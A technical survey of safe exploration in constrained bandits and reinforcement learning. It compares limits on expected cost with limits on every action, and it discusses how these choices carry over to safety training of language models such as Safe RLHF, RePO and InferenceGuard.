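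Wachi and colleagues take the same step for systems that move through a series of states. If the cost is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, a limit on the expected total cost is a limit on the expected number of unsafe visits. They then use Boole's inequality to show that the probability of at least one unsafe visit is no larger than the sum of the probabilities of an unsafe visit at each step, which equals the expected number of unsafe visits.

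Limiting the average number of unsafe steps is not equivalent to limiting the probability of an unsafe episode, as Mestres and colleagues point out. Suppose a robot spends 50 steps in a forbidden area in one episode out of a hundred. It averages half an unsafe step per episode, although only 1% of episodes are unsafe. A limit of 0.1 on the average number of unsafe steps would exclude this robot, while a 10% limit on the probability of an unsafe episode would allow it. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) rewrites limits on probability as limits on cumulative cost and then tightens them, so that the system stays safe with the required probability up to a chosen time.

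Boole's inequality implies that a bandit learner can keep the chance of any unsafe play in a whole run of 10,000 rounds below 5% by setting ε to 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005. It could then try an arm that might be unsafe only once in 200,000 rounds on average, which is 20 times the length of the run.

The indicator also doesn't measure severity. An arm with a mean cost of 0.51 counts the same as an arm with a mean cost of 1, and the learner may use its whole allowance on the worse one. At τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, a policy could play an arm of mean cost 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise play safe arms of mean cost 0.1. Its expected cost would be 0.145, which exceeds the original limit of 0.1 even though the policy satisfies the new one. The learner can avoid this by enforcing both limits, in which case some best policy mixes at most three arms.

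The harder problem is that the learner never observes u_a. For the robots that Mestres and colleagues describe, the designers specify the safe states in advance, so a collision is visible when it happens. In the clinical trial that Hu and colleagues describe, the cost is also an indicator, but it records whether a patient had an adverse event. One patient's outcome doesn't show whether the dose is unsafe, because chance can produce either outcome at a safe or an unsafe dose. The learner therefore has to estimate the dose's mean cost and compare it with τ.

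A cautious learner would set u_a to 1 until the pessimistic estimate of c_a falls to τ or below. Suppose τ = 0.5 and a new arm has a mean cost of 0.4. The learner needs about 920 plays to show that the arm is safe, assuming the usual margin for a 1% chance of error and an observed average equal to the true mean. At ε = 0.01, collecting those plays takes about 92,000 rounds. Under the original expected-cost limit, with a safe arm that costs nothing, the learner could play the new arm in half of all rounds from the start and collect them in under 1,900 rounds. If the new arm's mean cost were exactly 0.5, as for arm 3 in the simulation, the learner could not expect to prove it safe with any amount of data.

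The learner may keep playing unsafe arms even after it has identified them. If an unsafe arm has a higher reward than every safe arm, the best policy under the indicator limit plays it with probability ε for the rest of the run. Setting ε to zero would prevent this, but it would also restore the action-level limit, under which a learner with separate arms can never try a new one.

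## What keeping every action safe costs in reward and learning

Suppose a learner may play only safe arms, and only one arm is known to be safe at the start. Playing that arm gives no information about the others, and playing another arm may break the limit. Pacchiano and colleagues conclude that the problem can't be solved for separate arms when the limit applies to every action.

We can make their argument precise by comparing two problems with the same known safe arm. In the bad problem, every other arm is unsafe. In the good problem, one of the other arms is safe and earns more. Until the learner tries another arm, it sees only outcomes of the known safe arm, which have the same distribution in both problems, so the probability that it ever tries another arm is also the same in both. Trying another arm in the bad problem breaks the limit, so a learner guaranteed to stay within the limit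 with probability 1 − δ tries one with probability at most δ. In the good problem, the same learner therefore plays the known safe arm for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ.

If the known safe arm earns 0.5, the better one earns 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the expected regret over 10,000 rounds is at least 0.99 × 0.4 × 10,000 = 3,960. The learner incurs this regret because it can't find out that the better arm is safe. Rewards from unsafe arms play no part, since regret is measured against the best safe arm. Under the expected-cost limit, OPB avoids this loss by playing the better arm with a small probability at first.

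### What makes safe exploration possible

The argument fails if the learner has some other way to tell the two problems apart. When costs are linear, it can learn from blends of the safe action with other actions, which LC-LUCB uses to expand gradually outward from the safe action. Earlier data can also help, though someone had to collect it by playing an arm before it was known to be safe. If an arm's mean cost is 0.05 below the threshold, about 3,700 past plays are enough to show that it is safe, using the usual margin for a 1% chance of error and assuming the observed average equals the true mean.

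Knowing the order of the costs has limited use. Chen and colleagues describe dose-finding methods that assume a drug's benefit and risk both rise with the dose, which they consider suitable for a single drug but not for a trial of several different ones. Even for a single drug, the order doesn't show whether a dose higher than a known safe one is also safe. If 50 mg is safe, every lower dose is too, but the cost of 60 mg could be anything above the cost of 50 mg.

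The remaining option is to tolerate some unsafe plays, as the doubly optimistic method does. A learner that has to do well on every problem with separate arms cannot avoid some of them. Suppose τ = 0.1 and an unsafe arm has a mean cost of 0.3 and earns more than any safe arm. The main term of Chen and colleagues' lower bound is then ln T/d(0.3‖0.1), or about 60 plays in 10,000 rounds. By comparison, the best policy under the expected-cost limit in the OPB example gives such an arm a weight of 0.2, or 2,000 plays.

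Tolerating unsafe plays also removes the safety gap from the regret bound. Chen and colleagues prove that, whatever the arms' means, the expected regret of their method is at most

√(28KT ln T) + 6K ln ln T + 32.

This regret counts unsafe plays as well as lost reward. OPB's bound, by contrast, contains the factor 1 + 2(1 − r_0)/(τ − c_0), which is 21 in the earlier example. The comparison is imperfect because the benchmarks differ, but it suggests that the factor comes from having to meet a limit in every round and can be avoided when the learner only has to find out which arms are unsafe.

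### Nonlinear costs

Pacchiano and colleagues extend their method to nonlinear costs only under the expected-cost limit, arguing that the action-level limit would need strong assumptions about the set of actions. With linear costs, a blend that contains a share w of action a has a mean cost of (1 − w)c_0 + wc_a, so every play of the blend gives some information about c_a. In their nonlinear model, the actions are items in a set, and a blend of two items may not exist. The learner may then have no safe way to explore some actions that are in fact safe.

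This can happen even when intermediate actions exist. For example, a machine might run smoothly at low and high speeds but vibrate dangerously at medium ones. A learner that starts at low speed and increases it gradually has to stop before the dangerous range and may never find out that the high speeds are safe.

The result still allows safe exploration for some nonlinear costs. Suppose the learner knows that the mean cost rises by at most 0.01 for each unit of speed. From a speed with a mean cost of 0.05, it can go up by five units without exceeding τ = 0.1, measure the cost there and continue. It can reach any speed this way if the mean costs at the speeds in between are far enough below the threshold. This requires a reliable limit on how fast the cost can rise, which general nonlinear models don't provide.

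### How much reward mixing adds

To see how much reward mixing can add, let b be the best safe arm and u an unsafe arm. A policy that mixes only these two can give u a weight of at most w = (τ − c_b)/(c_u − c_b). If u earns more than b, the action-level limit therefore gives up

w(r_u − r_b) = (τ − c_b) × (r_u − r_b)/(c_u − c_b)

of reward per round. The right side is the cost allowance that b leaves unused, multiplied by the extra reward that u yields for each unit of extra cost.

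The table gives some examples for τ = 0.1.

| Best safe arm (reward, cost) | Unsafe arm (reward, cost) | Weight on the unsafe arm | Reward given up per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.5, 0.05 | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The loss is zero in the first row because the best safe arm uses the full allowance. It approaches the whole reward range when the safe arm has zero cost and zero reward, while the unsafe arm earns the maximum and is barely over the limit. In the last row, a learner under the action-level limit gives up 91% of the possible reward to avoid an excess cost of 0.01. That sacrifice is hard to defend if the threshold is a rough judgment, although raising the threshold to 0.11 would remove the loss without any mixing.

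The best mixture doesn't always include the best safe arm. Suppose that arm earns 0.5 at a cost of 0.1, exactly the limit, while another safe arm earns 0.4 at no cost and an unsafe arm earns 1 at a cost of 0.2. The formula gives a loss of zero when applied to the best safe arm, but an even mixture of the other two arms earns 0.7 at an expected cost of 0.1. To find the full loss, we have to check every pair of a safe and an unsafe arm and compare the highest reward from any allowed mixture with the best safe arm's reward.

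This check gives a loss of zero for both four-arm problems that Chen and colleagues simulated, so mixing has no advantage in either. Their comparison measures how many unsafe plays the policy-based methods make in such problems, but not what those methods gain when mixing helps.

In the arthritis data, mixing doses does increase the number of patients who respond. At the threshold of 0.21, the best policy under the expected-cost limit gives about 239 of every 1,000 patients the unsafe 300 mg dose and the rest the best safe dose, 75 mg. Compared with giving everyone 75 mg, about 16 more patients per 1,000 respond and 26 more get an infection. The extra infections are within the limit, but someone who weighs an infection as heavily as a response would prefer to give everyone 75 mg.

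### Why both kinds of regret can't be low

The next table uses the earlier two-arm example with τ = 0.1, where arm 2 is unsafe. It gives the expected regret over 10,000 rounds, both against the best mixture and under Chen and colleagues' measure, which adds 0.9 for each play of arm 2.

| Probability of playing arm 2 | Regret against the best mixture | Regret with unsafe plays charged |
|---|---|---|
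| 0 | 500 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 250 | 450 |
| 0.1 (the best mixture) | 0 | 900 |

No learner can keep both kinds of regret low. If n is the expected number of plays of arm 2, the regret against the best mixture is 0.05T − 0.5n, and the regret that penalizes unsafe plays is 0.9n. The first plus five-ninths of the second is always 0.05T, or 500 over 10,000 rounds, so at least one of them must grow in proportion to T. The doubly optimistic method plays arm 2 at most seven times in this example, so over 10,000 rounds its regret is at most 6.3 when unsafe plays are penalized, but at least 496.5 against the best mixture.

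The 500 is an amount of lost reward and the 900 is an amount of excess cost, so comparing them doesn't show that mixing does more harm than good. If we measured cost in units twice as large, the 900 would become 450 and the 500 would stay the same. Chen and colleagues take the larger of lost reward and excess cost, which implicitly counts one unit of each as equally bad. That may be reasonable when both are probabilities of comparable events, but a headache and a heart attack, for example, would need different weights.

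### Lower bounds on regret

A lower bound shows how much regret is unavoidable in the worst case. For separate arms under the expected-cost limit, Pacchiano and colleagues prove that every algorithm has a regret of at least

max(√((K − 1)T)/27, (1 − r_0)/(21(τ − c_0)²))

on some problem, provided that the run is long enough. For linear costs under the action-level limit, d√T/(8e²) replaces the term with the square root, where d is the number of entries in an action vector. The other term is the same.

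The terms that grow with T already apply to bandits without a safety limit. The term with the safety gap g = τ − c_0 comes from comparing two problems that differ only in the mean cost of one arm. In one problem, this cost is τ + 2g and the arm is a poor choice. In the other, it is τ − g and the arm belongs in the best policy. A learner with low regret has to behave differently in the two problems, so it must play the arm often enough to tell them apart. As the costs differ by only 3g, this takes a number of plays proportional to 1/g². In the problem where the arm is a poor choice, each of these plays loses an amount of reward proportional to 1 − r_0. (The published proof overstates the necessary number of plays by a factor of 9/4 but understates the loss from each play by a factor of 3, so the bound survives.)

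Pacchiano and colleagues' 2020 version of the bound had 1/(τ − c_0)² without the factor 1 − r_0. The factor makes sense because playing a safe arm that earns close to 1 gives up little reward.

With four arms, 10,000 rounds, r_0 = 0.5 and a safety gap of 0.05, the two terms are about 6.4 and 9.5. In a run 100 times as long, the first rises to 64, while the second, which depends on the safety gap, stays at 9.5. In OPB's upper bound, by contrast, the gap's effect grows with √T. The true effect of a small gap on regret lies between the two bounds, and Pacchiano and colleagues leave open whether the lower bound's dependence on the square of the gap is the best possible. They do show that a very small gap can make learning hopeless. If the gap is on the order of 1/√T and r_0 is at most 0.5, the unavoidable regret grows in proportion to T.

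Learning becomes harder as the ratio (1 − r_0)/(τ − c_0) gets larger, and the regret bound in the 2024 paper grows with this ratio. With r_0 = 0.5, shrinking the safety gap from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the ratio from 10 to 50 and the multiplier on the regret from 21 to 101. The paper's discussion of the bound describes this relationship correctly, but one sentence in the paper mistakenly states that learning becomes harder as the ratio gets smaller.

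### Why the rates don't settle the dispute

The lower bounds depend on the safety gap in the same way because they share a proof. To cover the action-level limit, Pacchiano and colleagues treat each policy over the arms as a single action, described by its vector of probabilities. The random draw of an arm becomes part of the noise in that action's outcome. Requiring the action's mean cost to be at most τ is then the same as requiring the policy's expected cost to be at most τ.

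Treating policies as actions is legitimate when proving a lower bound, but it would do little to protect patients. A trial could meet the action-level limit on paper while the same patients still got the unsafe doses. In a related point, Chen and colleagues say that Safe-LTS can't handle separate arms unless policies take the place of actions.

The upper bounds for LC-LUCB and OPLB also grow at the same rate. OPLB's bound has an extra term because the action it draws differs from its policy's average, but that term also grows as √T.

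Two algorithms whose regret grows at the same rate can still differ greatly in reward. Suppose doctors can dilute drug A or drug B but can't combine them, and giving neither has no cost and no reward. At full strength, A earns 0.5 at a cost of 0.05, and B earns 0.9 at a cost of 0.3. These actions form a star-convex set, so LC-LUCB can explore both drugs safely. With τ = 0.1, the best safe action is A at full strength, which earns 0.5, because the strongest safe dose of B earns only 0.3. The best policy under the expected-cost limit gives A to 80% of patients and B to 20%, both at full strength, and earns 0.58. Both algorithms' regret grows as √T, but LC-LUCB's is measured against 0.5 and OPLB's against 0.58. A learner that always chose the best safe action would have no regret by LC-LUCB's measure, but a regret of 800 over 10,000 rounds by OPLB's.

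### Playing the average action

This difference would disappear if the doctors could combine the two drugs, giving every patient 80% of a full dose of A and 20% of a full dose of B. With linear costs and rewards, this combination would have a cost of 0.1 and a reward of 0.58, the same as the mixed policy's expected cost and reward.

The same is true for any policy when the actions form a convex set and rewards and costs are linear. The policy's average action, which weights each action vector by its probability, is also an available action because the set is convex. It has the same expected cost and reward as the policy because both are linear. If the policy meets the expected-cost limit, the average action therefore meets the action-level limit. The best safe action earns as much as the best policy that meets the expected-cost limit, so no patient has to get an unsafe dose.

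The learner doesn't need to know the true costs to make this substitution. Pacchiano and colleagues show that a policy's pessimistic cost and optimistic reward also depend only on its average action. If OPLB and LC-LUCB have the same data and the set of actions is convex, they therefore solve the same problem in each round, and LC-LUCB plays the average action of a policy that OPLB could choose. The remaining difference is that LC-LUCB may learn more slowly, as in the earlier blending example.

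Many choices can't be divided. A surgeon can't perform four-fifths of one operation and a fifth of another, and a website can't show a visitor the average of two pages. Randomizing is the only way to mix such choices, so the full reward difference remains.

When responses are nonlinear, the result depends on how they curve. If a drug's risk rises with the square of the dose, giving everyone 5 mg carries half the risk of giving half the patients 10 mg and the others nothing. If the benefit also levels off at higher doses, 5 mg for everyone is both safer and more beneficial than that mixture, so even a learner under the expected-cost limit should prefer it.

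The dispute is sharpest when a drug has no benefit below some minimum dose. Imagine an antibiotic that cures 90% of patients at 10 mg or more and nobody at lower doses, with a risk of 0.016 per mg. At τ = 0.1, the action-level limit allows at most 6.25 mg, which cures nobody. The expected-cost limit also allows giving 10 mg to 62.5% of patients and nothing to the rest, because the average dose is still 6.25 mg. This cures about 56% of all patients, but each patient who gets the drug faces a 16% risk.

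## The same choice in multi-step control and in language models

In a bandit, one patient's dose has no effect on the next patient, whereas a robot's action at one moment affects where it is at the next. The standard model for problems like the robot's is the constrained Markov decision process, in which an episode lasts up to H steps. At each step, the learner observes a state, draws an action from its policy for that state, receives a reward and incurs a cost. The state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Most methods require the expected total cost of an episode to stay within a budget. If an episode has only one step, this requirement is the expected-cost limit for a bandit.

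In multi-step control, a limit on expected cost averages over the robot's random actions, the states that follow and the steps of the episode. Suppose a delivery robot takes ten steps per episode, and each step has a cost of 1 if the robot has a collision and 0 otherwise. Nine steps are on an empty pavement and have zero cost. At the other step, the robot reaches a road that is busy in half of all episodes. When the road is busy, the robot crosses with probability 0.5, and crossing has a mean cost of 0.08. Waiting or crossing a clear road has zero cost. The table compares a threshold of τ = 0.01 for each step with the corresponding budget of 0.1 for the episode.

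| What the limit applies to | Expected cost | Threshold | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a busy road | 0.08 | 0.01 | No |
| The policy at a busy road | 0.04 | 0.01 | No |
| The policy at the road, busy or clear | 0.02 | 0.01 | No |
| The whole episode | 0.02 | 0.1 | Yes |

Even if the road were always busy and the robot always crossed, the episode's expected cost would be 0.08, still within the budget. The nine harmless steps leave enough of the budget unused to cover the dangerous one. So, unlike in a bandit, a policy that never randomizes can meet its expected-cost limit and still take an unsafe action in every episode.

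Averaging over episodes can also hide very bad ones. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard methods on simulated robot navigation, with a cost budget of 25 for an episode of up to 1,000 steps. On one task, Constrained Policy Optimization had a mean cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. It earned a reward of only 2.9, while three methods that exceeded the budget, with mean costs of 47 to 52, earned over 25. Each episode had a new layout of hazards, and the robots did not randomize their actions during the test, so the bad episodes came from the situations the robots met rather than from unlucky draws of their actions.

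Stricter training did not solve the problem on this task. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stronger limit, and the reward collapsed while the worst tenth of episodes still had an average cost of more than about 130. On two simulated running tasks, however, training with a lower budget brought the worst tenth within the original budget without losing the reward. They suggest that the tasks differ in how often a policy can produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding.

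### Limiting each episode or each step

None of those five methods guarantees safety while it learns. Pacchiano and colleagues describe methods with per-episode guarantees, by Efroni and colleagues (2020), Liu and colleagues (2021) and Bura and colleagues (2022), as starting with a known safe policy and keeping the expected cost of every episode below the threshold. The method of Liu and colleagues combines optimism about rewards with pessimism about costs, as OPB does.

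*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) describes the work of Efroni and colleagues differently, as limiting the total violation without preventing it. For S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T total steps, it gives a bound on both regret and violation that grows as S^(3/2)H²√(AT), up to logarithmic factors. Under such a bound, the average violation shrinks towards zero, but early episodes may exceed the budget.

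Amani and colleagues apply a limit at every step, but their two algorithms use different limits. SLUCB-QVI requires every action to have a mean cost of at most τ in the state where the learner takes it. RSLUCB-QVI requires only that the policy's expected cost in each state be at most τ. At a busy road, the robot could never cross under SLUCB-QVI, but it could cross with probability 0.01/0.08 = 0.125 under RSLUCB-QVI. Harmless steps elsewhere would not change either result. Pacchiano and colleagues summarize the paper as limiting the expected cost of the action taken in each state, which describes SLUCB-QVI but not RSLUCB-QVI.

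Both algorithms assume that transitions, rewards and costs are linear in known features, and that the learner knows a safe action in every state. SLUCB-QVI also needs star-convex sets of actions, for the same reason as LC-LUCB. The regret of both grows as κ√(d³H³T), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and

κ = 1 + 2H/(τ − c_0),

with the smallest safety gap in any state. For a gap of 0.05, κ is 41 if H = 1, the same as the multiplier in the first version of OPB, and 401 if H = 10. The bonus has to grow with H because a learner that can't yet take the best action at one step may lose reward at all the later steps too.

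It is a strong assumption that every state has a safe action. A car that approaches a wall too fast may have no safe action left, even if accelerating did no harm at the time. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) therefore allow for unsafe states in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*. They apply the limit to every transition that could occur, so an action with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a blackout counts as unsafe. Their algorithm, LSVI-NEW, works backward from the last step and excludes actions that could lead to a state it can't show to be safe.

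To do this, the learner must know which states can follow each action, though not how likely they are. It could end up in an unsafe state that it overlooked, or never try the best action because it wrongly thought that action could lead to an unsafe state. The learner must also start with known safe behavior that covers every state it can lead to.

The table compares each method's limit and how fast its regret grows, ignoring logarithmic factors. Regret is relative to the best policy under that method's own limit, and g is the safety gap or, for LSVI-NEW, a similar safety parameter.

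| Method | What must stay within the limit | Averages over, besides noise | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues | Expected total cost of an episode, with some violation | Action draws, next states and steps | S^(3/2)H²√(AT) |
| RSLUCB-QVI | The policy's expected cost in each state | Action draws | d^(3/2)H^(5/2)√T/g |
| SLUCB-QVI | Each action's mean cost | Nothing | d^(3/2)H^(5/2)√T/g |
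| LSVI-NEW | The cost of every possible transition | Nothing | d^(3/2)H^(5/2)√T/g |

As with bandits, the stricter limits do not change how fast regret grows, but they need stronger assumptions. Shi and colleagues also prove a lower bound on regret that grows as the larger of d√(HT) and H/g², so some dependence on g is unavoidable.

### Average harm in language-model training

A language model's policy is its probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In bandit terms, the prompt is the context and the response is the action. Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model to people's preferences between responses and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

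Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a cost model trained on judgments of harmfulness. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes it, training maximizes the average reward subject to a limit on the average cost. The method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and adjusts λ during training to balance the reward against the limit. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls this the standard constrained form of RLHF. According to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), many researchers replace a limit on the responses themselves with a looser one on the expected cost because this makes training feasible.

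Safe RLHF limits the average cost over both prompts and responses. This limit is looser than the one Hu and colleagues impose on expected cost in every context, and resembles the trial that averaged over old and young patients. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call the resulting problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model's response to one prompt has a cost of −10 and its response to another has a cost of 5, where any cost above 0 is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though the second response is harmful.

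Negative costs let low-cost answers offset high-cost ones by more than in the bandit examples. The earlier bound on how often a policy can take actions far above the threshold no longer applies, because it relies on Markov's inequality, which requires nonnegative costs. A negative score is also hard to interpret as a benefit, since an especially harmless answer to one user does not undo the harm of a dangerous answer to another.

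Whether the average meets the limit also depends on which prompts people send. In the example, the average stays at or below 0 only if at most two-thirds of the prompts are of the second type, and a malicious user can send only that type. Someone who cares only about total harm might still accept an average over prompts, but then the mix of prompts in training has to match the mix in use.

### Penalizing each harmful response

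Peng and colleagues instead require every response to every prompt to have a cost of at most 0. Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so a very safe response can't offset a harmful one in the average. If that average is zero, the language model almost never gives a response that the cost model scores as unsafe.

In practice, RePO trains the model for helpfulness alone on responses that the cost model classifies as safe, and adds a penalty for cost on the others. The penalty's weight never falls during training, but it has an upper limit, so a high enough reward can still outweigh the penalty. The training therefore does not guarantee the strict requirement.

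Peng and colleagues tested RePO on two models, Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B. They compared it with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which also limits expected cost but trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other. They used the cost model to rate responses to test prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, and GPT-4 to rate responses to 100 of those prompts and to prompts from other datasets.

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
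|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, initial | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, initial | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B, SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF version of Llama illustrates the compensation problem. Its average cost is well below the limit of 0, yet the same cost model classifies 23% of its responses as unsafe. RePO reduces this share to 8.5%. Compared with the initial model, RePO slightly raises the average reward, while Safe RLHF lowers it.

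The ranking is more reliable than the absolute figures. The cost model that rated the responses also supplied the penalties in RePO's training, so its errors affect both the training and the ratings. GPT-4 rated about 30% of RePO's responses unsafe, although partly on different prompts. The cost model's and GPT-4's ratings also differ on which method, Safe RLHF or SACPO, made Alpaca safer.

### Limits on the worst responses

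Several methods give more weight to the worst responses without limiting every response. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method that maximizes the average reward of the worst responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts. Better responses to a prompt can't offset the worst ones, but high rewards on one prompt can still offset low rewards on another.

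*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the full distribution of a model's costs with that of a reference model. Its method, RAD, ranks the costs of each model's responses from lowest to highest and compares costs of the same rank. It then adds up the improvements at the ranks where the new model is better and requires the total to be large enough. They report that RAD made responses more harmless than Safe RLHF did, including on prompts unlike those in training, and remained competitive in helpfulness.

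The basic version of RAD counts only improvements, so it can accept a model whose highest costs have risen. Suppose the reference model's costs are 2 for 90% of its responses and 5 for the rest, while the new model's costs are 0 and 10 in the same proportions. The measured improvement is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, because the increase from 5 to 10 is not subtracted. RAD would accept the new model if it required an improvement of 1. A weighted version can focus on the highest costs, where this model shows no improvement. Both versions pool the responses to all prompts, so the answers to a particular prompt may still get worse.

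*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) limits how many examples in a safety dataset get worse when developers fine-tune a model for a new task. An example gets worse when the model becomes less likely to give a desired safe response, measured by the rise in that response's negative log-probability. This measure may rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of the examples. A limit of 0.05 on the average rise would be much weaker, since almost half of the examples could exceed 0.1 even if none improved.

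Counting examples above a threshold doesn't work with gradient-based training, so the method uses a smooth enough substitute. With the paper's settings, the constraint simplifies to keeping the average of max(rise, 0) at or below 0.005. By Markov's inequality, the rise can then exceed 0.1 on at most 5% of the examples. Like RePO, the method uses an average, but improvements on some examples can't offset harm on others.

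They tested it on Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with harmful examples making up half of the fine-tuning data. A moderation classifier rated responses to 700 harmful prompts. On the grade-school mathematics task, ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen-3.5-4B raised the share of harmful responses from 35% to 64% and math accuracy from 17% to 63%. The new method kept harmful responses at 36% but raised math accuracy to only 27%. The seven other defenses in the comparison use different training methods, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of replacing an average limit.

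The method can only preserve the safety that a model already has. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 79% of the prompts before fine-tuning on a sentiment task and to 78% afterward. The limit also applies to the probabilities of fixed responses in the safety dataset, not to the responses the model later generates.

### Almost-sure safety at inference

Developers can also enforce a limit while the model writes, without retraining it. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats each token (a word or part of a word) as an action and the text so far as the state. Its method, InferenceGuard, starts each response with a safety budget and subtracts the cost of each new piece of text. In the theory, exhausting the budget brings an infinite penalty, so if an optimal policy with a finite expected penalty exists, it must stay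 within the budget with probability 1.

This theorem does not guarantee that the practical method will find such a policy. InferenceGuard samples several continuations from the model, keeps the most promising and repeats. It uses a large finite penalty and, in one version, a trained predictor of whether the finished response will stay within the budget. If none of the sampled continuations is safe, the method may return an unsafe response.

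The test used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and a learned cost model, with a budget of 10 per response. Ji and colleagues compared InferenceGuard with several other ways of guiding a model's output, including choosing the best of several complete responses. InferenceGuard had the highest safety rates, 91.04% for Alpaca-7B and 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, which had already had safety training. About one Alpaca response in 11 therefore exceeded a limit that should hold almost surely in the theory. Even if Beaver responded safely to all 3,400 test prompts, its true rate of unsafe responses could still be almost 0.09% at 95% confidence.

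The proof also requires nonnegative costs. If a cost model gave negative scores, as in the tests by Peng and colleagues, a harmless passage could restore part of the budget that a harmful one had used. Setting negative scores to zero would prevent this.

Tetteh and Fleming tried a similar budget tracker on robots, but it did not make the worst episodes safe without losing the reward. Language models have an advantage here because a program can discard a harmful draft before anyone reads it, while a robot can't take back a collision. The advantage disappears if a model's output has immediate effects, such as sending a message.

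The table shows which averages remain under each method.

| Method | Average that remains | Judge of safety in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Over prompts and responses | Cost model and GPT-4, in the tests of RePO |
| RAD | Over prompts and responses at each cost rank, relative to a reference model | Evaluations of harmlessness on two prompt datasets |
| RePO | None in the stated limit; average excess cost in training | Cost model and GPT-4 |
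| Limit on worsened examples | Over a fixed set of safety examples | Moderation classifier |
| InferenceGuard | None over prompts or responses; costs add up within a response | Cost model |

All of these methods also depend on how accurately a model or a dataset represents harm. Suppose 56% of a model's draft responses are harmful, and a cost model detects 95% of the harmful ones while passing every harmless one. Of every 1,000 drafts, 440 harmless and 28 harmful ones pass. If a program shows users only the drafts that pass, 6% of the responses they see will be harmful, even though the cost model rated all of them safe. These errors may also be concentrated on particular prompts, so some users can face a much higher rate.
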